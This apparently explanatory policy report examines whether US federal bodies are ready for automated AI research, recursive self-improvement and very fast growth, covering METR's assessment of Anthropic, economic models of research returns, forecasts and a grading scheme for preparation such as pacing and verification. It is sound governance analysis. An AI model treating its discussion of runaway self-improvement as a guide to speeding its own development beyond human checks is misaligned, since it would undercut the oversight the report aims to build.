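# Whether US policymakers are preparing for self-improving AI and very rapid AI-driven growth

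## Self-improving AI, rapid growth and the federal bodies concerned

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, such as writing training code, running experiments, preparing data and checking results. Frontier companies, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already use their own models for a good deal of this work. Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). "Full" automation would mean that AI systems ran the whole process. Some researchers expect this trend to greatly speed up AI progress and then economic growth, and they want the US federal government to prepare. Others think the danger is overstated, or that the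 likely remedies would be worse than the danger.

People use "self-improving AI" to describe several different events, and a government could be ready for one but not another.

### Automation, acceleration and growth

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Companies disagree about how much of the loop must run without people for the term to apply. Under a loose definition, it began years ago, because engineers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun points out in the ABC News article. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term just as loosely, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

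An intelligence explosion is a much stronger claim. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. This is a property of equations, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen in reality. A survey, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), describes it in terms of exponential growth, which would include progress at the same percentage rate every year. The definition in months and years is the useful one for a government, because laws and budgets also take months and years.

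The idea of self-improving AI goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good's hypothetical loop might run as follows in a present-day company. The company trains a model that can do some research tasks and runs many copies of it on its own chips. The copies write code and run experiments alongside the human staff, in effect adding researchers. Together they find ways to train a better model on the same chips, or to run an equally good one more cheaply. The company puts the new model to work almost at once, and it takes over more of the research or does it faster. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan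 and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if models reached expert level at today's running costs.

None of this requires the company to sell or publish anything. Internal deployment, a company's own use of its model, often comes before public release, so the loop could repeat several times before an outsider noticed.

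Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could keep each round of improvement from coming faster than the last. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation. Some steps take time, since a large training run can last three months or more. Salvaggio (2026) expands on the third friction in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that much of the recent progress came on problems whose answers a program can check automatically, such as coding problems, and that this does not show models are improving at the rest of research. If frictions like these are strong enough, a company could automate most of its research and still see AI progress continue at about its old pace. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, as Cunningham and colleagues also say.

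Economists use one number, the returns to research effort, or r, to summarise how the benefit of extra research labour compares with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. On a steady growth path, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows by 10 percent a year and quality by 12 percent, r is 1.2. When research is fully automated, r becomes decisive because software quality then determines the amount of research effort. For example, a model that runs at half the cost gives a company twice as many AI researchers for the same budget.

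In Chan and colleagues' version, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. If, for illustration, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2 and each doubling of quality raises the growth rate by about 41 percent. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.5 and each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 29 percent. So after full automation, progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows while it is below 1. The formula leaves out limits on computing power and data, which could stop an acceleration even with r above 1.

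Faster AI progress is also distinct from faster economic growth. Explosive growth means economic growth many times the 2 to 3 percent a year usual in rich countries, and economists often set the threshold at 30 percent. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years, compared with about 28 years at 2.5 percent. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which raise output elsewhere. Models could become very good at tuning their successors' training code while construction and nursing changed little. The federal government would then face the security problems of very capable systems without a large rise in tax revenue.

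Growth could also take off through the automation of production. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. It is uncertain how much automation is needed outside the AI companies, and it may be little. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation in other sectors is enough to produce a "singularity" within six years, the point where growth in the model becomes infinite and the model is no longer a usable forecast.

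### Who can act in Washington

The president directs the federal agencies, so the White House can usually move first. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies, but it does not regulate companies. The White House also has a National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. In October 2026 the administration added an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, though some experts call the label more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

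The federal body closest to the technology is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, and the administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is to arrange voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not automated AI research.

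CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials will answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Critics fear political interference with CAISI's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

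Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has coercive power because it administers export controls. It can forbid the sale of advanced chips to a given country or buyer, or require a licence first, and it can penalise companies that disobey. These powers cover goods, software and technology that go to foreigners. They give the bureau no general authority over what an American company does with its own chips in its own American data centre.

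The intelligence agencies tell the president what other countries are doing, including how far Chinese AI laboratories have progressed. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them, also chairs the Super Intelligence Force. But the agencies do not regulate industry, and the law restricts their spying on Americans, so they are poorly suited to finding out what happens inside an American AI company. The Pentagon ordinarily has influence as a very large customer. It can write conditions into its contracts or decline to buy, so companies that want its business have to take its demands into account.

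Congress works mostly through committees, which hold hearings, draft bills and can subpoena testimony and documents. Some committees also decide how much money an agency such as CAISI gets. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). After committee approval, such a bill becomes law only if the full House and the Senate pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Until one does, the administration of the day largely decides CAISI's name and duties.

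### Statutes, orders, rules and promises

A statute is the strongest instrument available short of amending the Constitution. It can bind private companies, federal agencies and the president, and it stays in force after an election unless Congress repeals it, a court rules it unconstitutional, or it reaches an expiry date Congress wrote into it. The same features make it slow to pass and awkward to correct, which is a real drawback when the technology changes every few months.

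An executive order is a written directive from the president that mainly applies to the federal government. For example, President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but private companies can still say "AI". After the order, top NASA officials pushed staff to speed up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems, as Dinner (2026) describes in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

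*Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from Congress's research service, explains that a president's order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Courts still use a test from 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Under that test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress has decided. A president who wanted to halt an AI company's research would therefore have to find a statute that authorised it or take a sizeable legal risk.

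Executive orders are also easy to reverse. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of an order on notices telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush restored the policy in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a defence statute to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term.

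An agency rule binds private parties and carries penalties, but only within the authority a statute gives the agency. The agency ordinarily has to publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the important ones before it issues the final rule, which often takes a year or more. Repealing a rule generally requires the same steps. A court can also strike a rule down, and Congress has a fast procedure for cancelling recent ones. Export controls are exempt from most of this, so the Bureau of Industry and Security can change its rules almost overnight. Officials in a hurry may therefore use export controls even for domestic problems.

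Voluntary commitments bind only those who make them, and usually only for as long as they choose. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI tests models before their release. It also said that the government and its earlier partners had renegotiated their older agreements to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary too (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such commitments can be made within weeks and can cover things that no statute yet does. But a company has the most reason to abandon them when a rival is pulling ahead, which is what would happen in an intelligence explosion.

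### Preparing and mentioning

Public statements are weak evidence of whether the federal government is ready for largely automated AI research and the growth that might follow. When a senator warns about recursive self-improvement at a hearing, no agency gains data, staff or authority as a result.

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. If a rule takes a year to write and self-improving AI compresses years of progress into months, a rule begun after the warning signs appear will arrive too late. They conclude that "we are not sufficiently prepared", and the group includes senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's in-house institute has asked how to run a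 "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, an exercise that would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. Such a drill would show whether people know whom to call and what they may lawfully order.

Preparing, then, means having several things in place before they are needed: measurements of how far automation has gone, an official responsible for deciding, and legal powers that would survive a court challenge. It also requires methods for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast automated AI research advances, and for verification, which means using technical methods and inspections to check that a company or country keeps to such a limit. The economy and the public finances need their own plans. Any of these powers could do harm if misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism for slowing AI research could let a government slow every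 company except a favoured one, so the limits on each power need as much advance work as the power itself.

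## How strong the evidence is that AI progress will accelerate

Officials deciding how much to spend on preparation, and how soon, need to know whether AI is already speeding up AI research. They also need to know whether progress would keep getting faster if companies automated the rest of that research, or settle at some new pace. People often confuse these two questions. The case that AI is speeding up research today is fairly good, though the size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence comes mostly from inside one company, Anthropic, where outsiders can check little of it. The case for a runaway speed-up after full automation is much weaker because it relies on economic models fitted to limited historical data, and well-informed people disagree about the timing by more than a decade.

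### What the companies report

AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 percent by May 2026, Chan and colleagues report. Their source is *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. In it, Anthropic wrote that it was "not there yet" and that such self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

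Code is only one input to research, and it takes little effort to produce once a model writes it. A model may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and researchers can now ask for tools and tests they would never have bothered to write by hand. A company could let AI write nearly all its code and still find good ideas at about the same rate as before.

Anthropic's figures on whole pieces of work come closer to what an official wants to know. Between March and August 2026, the share of R&D work that its models completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. The rise is steep, but it covers five months at one company, which decides what counts as a piece of work and as high-level supervision. The models also presumably took over the easier work first. OpenAI says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google says the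 same of almost all work that involves writing code, but neither gives a percentage that anyone could track over time.

Companies also survey their staff about how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one such survey, which Anthropic had used in a risk report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but thought the survey did little to support it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

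Tests on research tasks are easier to interpret. METR measures how long a task takes a human expert and then checks whether a model can do it. In 2023 the best systems could do tasks that take an expert a few seconds, and they can now do tasks that take hours to days. Chan and colleagues estimate that this task length has recently doubled about every three months. If the trend held, models could do projects of several months by mid-2028. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended trial in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an unsolved problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. But in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish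 in hours or days.

None of this shows that AI progress as a whole has become faster. For that, someone has to measure the progress.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best attempt so far to assess this acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down during the assessment.

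According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

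METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 using other assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks,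 and judged that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

Unreleased models are an important part of the evidence for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that, based on public models alone, it can be argued that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace of progress was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out, while METR says only that they make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. In either case, a government that watches only public releases would miss the most relevant models.

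METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

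In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be consistent with overall progress only doubling in speed. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.) Overall capability depends on both training compute and methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by roughly the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster.

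Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. A company whose researchers start testing more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing power for those tests. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training runs, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a company needs about 3.5 times as much labour to double progress through labour alone. Doubling both labour and compute also doubles progress, but labour then accounts for only 55 percent of the gain. Counting the extra compute this way brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half.

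It matters in practice whether acceleration comes from more compute or from AI's help with research, because a government can count and restrict chips much more easily than it can restrict how much a model helps a researcher. AI is arguably the cause in both cases, since a company may have bought the compute because AI made it worth buying.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

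Anthropic's reason is fair, and it would apply to any company in the same position. If the details would help competitors go faster, publishing them could cause the acceleration that people worry about. But withholding them leaves an official relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR says. There are other reasons for some caution. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR disclosed all of this itself, which counts in its favour.

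Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that might stop the acceleration in the coming year. This may be the most important of these findings for a government, and it is among the hardest for the public to check.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be able to plausibly attribute the speed-up to automation rather than to compute or other inputs.

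Anthropic's position changed quickly over a few months. In its August 2026 risk report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that an unpublished version was less firm. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

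In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The announcement is a forecast. It comes from the people with the most information, in a legal document where a false statement can be costly, though a company selling shares may want investors to hear that its product is improving quickly. Cotra goes further than Anthropic and reads METR's report as showing that the company has already reached the threshold. The report does not quite show this, because METR and Anthropic use different baselines. Anthropic compares today's pace with the *fastest* sustained pace of the past, while METR compares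 it with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow. A doubling by METR's measure could therefore be less than a doubling by Anthropic's.

The delay is more troubling than the wording. If the July models had crossed the early warning threshold, about four months passed before the company announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. At double speed, four months would bring as much progress as eight months at the old pace.

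### What might follow full automation

Researchers use the returns to research effort, r, and a model to assess whether progress would keep accelerating once AI systems did all the research. This cannot be inferred from a doubling under partial automation.

Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists commonly use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the effective amount of research labour, λ is the response to extra labour, and β is the growing difficulty of new ideas. The ratio of λ to β is r. E grows as fast as the company can hire when the researchers are human, but becomes proportional to A once research is fully automated. Substituting A for E and dividing both sides by A then gives the growth rate stated earlier, proportional to A^(λ−β).

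The values come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, a difference of 0.39. With these averages, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

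The remaining input is the length of the first doubling, which Chan and colleagues set at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on down to about two weeks for the ninth. All nine take about 17 months, after which progress is ten times as fast as today.

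The 17 months begin at *full* automation, which no company has reached, so this is not a prediction that AI progress will be ten times faster by the spring of 2028. The figure also depends heavily on the exact value of r. If λ exceeds β by only 0.1, r is about 1.1, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last, and the same calculation gives about five years instead of 17 months. Software would also have to improve about ten-billion-fold along the way, compared with a few hundred-fold under the central values. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 at some point because software efficiency has physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are.

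The uncertainty in r is large enough to change the conclusion about whether AI progress will accelerate. For two of the three subfields, the 90 percent credible interval includes values below 1, at which progress would fade, and in one case it extends down to 0.38. For the third, the interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

The central estimates may also be off. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when companies were adding computing power very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra computing power. The average λ of 1.40 seems to be a sign of this, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas one would expect some of the newcomers to duplicate each other's work. If computing power did inflate the estimates, r would be lower than the historical figure when the stock of chips is fixed. Other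 errors would make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a smarter model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by the number of authors publishing in a field, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

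Nor has anyone tested equations of this type at such speeds. Economists have checked them against growth of a few percent a year.

The model gives a respectable reason to think that acceleration after full automation is possible, and perhaps more likely than not if nothing else slows progress, but it provides very little evidence for any particular date.

### What could slow it down

This calculation accounts for only one of the four frictions listed earlier, that ideas get harder to find. The evidence on the other three is limited.

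Computing power is the most serious constraint. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and that a model uses about half a million for a day of research. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But these researchers would all have to share the same number of chips for experiments as before.

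Whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how large AI experiments have to be. Limited data from a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not be enough in that case, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Computing power would be much less of a constraint if researchers could learn what works from small experiments and extrapolate. They already do this for some things, such as predicting how a model's performance will improve with size. But the value of some ideas only becomes clear at large scale. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training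 runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, which seems right.

Data could run short too. On present trends, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly got around this by having models make many attempts and learn from the successful ones. This method needs a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. Much AI research has one, because an agent can change the training code and see whether the model trains faster, whereas a biologist may have to wait weeks for an experiment. A data shortage may therefore slow AI research less than it slows AI's progress in other fields, and a government could see very fast improvement in models' ability to build models well before it saw the same in medicine.

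A large training run can take three months or more. With the doubling times above, the third doubling of software quality would take less time than one of these runs, and the ninth would take two weeks. A company could not keep to that schedule if it had to train a new model from scratch for every improvement. It would have to improve existing models after training or use its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Both are possible, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either can go.

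Tasks that AI cannot speed up also limit how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose ten days of a 100-day project are spent on such tasks, for example decisions that managers insist on making themselves. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is about five times as fast. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes ten days, so the speedup is at most tenfold. If AI could not speed up a quarter of the work, the limit would be fourfold.

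This is a strong argument against progress becoming infinite, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion as the term is used here, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. The share of tasks that are hard to automate may also shrink as models improve. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has a good list of the tasks that will remain hard to automate, or has measured how much time they take. Anthropic could probably compile a list from its own records, and some of what METR learned about bottlenecks has been redacted.

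### The doubters and the forecasts

In August 2026 Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, as Fist and colleagues report, while Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a new, steeper trend. METR's later work explains part of the difference, but not all of it, since it could include unreleased models and two more months of data. METR's figure for all developers together is 1.4, and its lowest alternative estimate for Anthropic is 1.1, which is close to no change.

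A total can also start growing faster when the growth rates of its parts haven't changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. Excluding Google's Gemini, the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

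METR's assessment does little to answer Salvaggio's objection that recent progress came largely on problems whose answers a program can check. METR measured well-specified tasks and says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Its result shows that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks faster than before, but not that they are getting better at choosing which problem to work on, which is where doubters expect self-improvement to stall. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. This is some evidence that AI can make such choices well, but it leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

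Fist and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that companies will automate everything and that progress will merely carry on at its present rate.

Still, the people who have updated their views this autumn have mostly come to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026. All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at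 virtually all tasks before 2028.

Benjamin Todd gets similar dates by extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Company leaders have given similar timelines. Sam Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one to two years from building its next generation autonomously. A simple METR model from February projected slower progress, with AI doing over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

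The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take much longer, and gave a median date of 2040 in a debate on November 27, 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the debate as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

These forecasts are less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and Todd's extrapolation also uses Anthropic's data. If the true speed-up there were a factor of 1.3 instead of 2, several of the short timelines would lengthen together. The forecasters also predict different events. A system that can replace the best researchers may not be able to do 99 percent of a company's research tasks, and neither ability guarantees that progress will keep accelerating.

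Officials do not have to decide which forecaster is right, however. Even Erdil, the most sceptical forecaster here, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is about two years away, and writing an ordinary federal rule can take more than half that time.

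## What preparation would consist of and how to judge it

Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities: find out how far companies have automated AI research, be able to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. These are too broad to grade. For example, a government might have the technology to inspect data centres but no law that lets inspectors in. It would then be well advanced on the technical part of "steer and constrain" without having started on the legal part. Splitting the priorities gives five tasks that an observer can check separately.

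### Five tasks

Preparation would start with measuring automation, because officials cannot set a threshold for something they do not measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report what share of research contributions AI systems produce, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. The spending figures would also narrow the range of estimates for r. A stronger policy would station outside auditors at the companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

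The second task is to settle who reads the measurements and decides how to act on them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) cites the 9/11 Commission's finding that the government had the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks, but that different agencies held different parts of it. The paper proposes a standing group of agencies that would write "playbooks" for AI, setting out which powers the government could use in each scenario and how a warning would reach the people who can use them.

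The third task is to hold legal powers that would survive a challenge in court. The fourth is to be able to slow automated research and check that companies comply. Chan and colleagues mention limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. These tasks are separate because a lawful order achieves little if nobody can tell whether a company is using its chips to train a new model or to serve customers.

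The fifth task is to prepare the economy, which includes emergency plans for a sudden loss of jobs and budget plans for a government that relies heavily on taxing wages.

This list omits some of what Chan and colleagues recommend, such as medical defences against AI-designed viruses, support for safety research, and safeguards on the government's own use of AI. These measures matter, but a government would want them even if AI progress never accelerated, so adopting them is weaker evidence that it has prepared for acceleration.

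### Three grades

A task is "done" if the government could act tomorrow without first passing a law, hiring people or creating a procedure. It is "begun" if an agency has the money, staff or legal duty to do it and work is under way. Anything less is "only talked about", including a bill that has not become law. Agencies cannot act on a bill, though a well-drafted one shortens the time until they can act.

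| Task | Done | Begun | Only talked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure automation | Every frontier company must report the same figures, covering internal models, and government staff can check them | Some companies report voluntarily, or an agency tests some unreleased models for research ability | Officials call for transparency |
| Settle who decides | A written order names one official, the warning signs that oblige that official to act, and a route to the president, and the people involved have rehearsed it | A body with a chair and a deadline exists, but it has no agreed warning signs or no authority over other agencies | Several agencies claim the lead, or none does |
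| Hold usable legal powers | A statute supports each order the government expects to give, with limits and court review | Government lawyers are matching likely orders to statutes and listing the gaps | Officials assume that some emergency law would cover it |
| Slow research and check compliance | Thresholds exist, and inspectors have shown in a trial that they can confirm a pause | Agencies are drafting thresholds or paying for prototypes of inspection technology | Leaders say they favour guardrails |
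| Prepare the economy | Support for workers and new sources of revenue start at stated triggers, and agencies can pay people quickly | Budget offices are modelling very fast growth, and agencies are collecting better data on jobs | Politicians warn about lost jobs |

A draft amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 shows how the grades work. It calls for war games on how advanced AI could cause a national security crisis, and for written plans for the government's response. Its list of capabilities to watch includes research that produces "increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". The proposal is close to what Chan and colleagues ask for, but a draft text alone counts only as talk. The work would count as begun once officials with a budget were organising the first war game, and as done once they had run it, fixed whatever went wrong and put the plans into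 force.

A grade for preparation can also fall if plans go out of date. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and, according to Egan and colleagues, did not substantially revise it for eight years. An eight-year-old AI plan would have been written before ChatGPT was released.

### Why preparation has to come first

Suppose a government task force, such as the Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026 (CBS News), takes 120 days to review AI policy. At today's pace, AI will have made 120 days of progress by the time the task force reports. At double the pace, it will have made as much progress as now takes 240 days. At ten times the pace, it will have made as much as now takes 1,200 days, or over three years.

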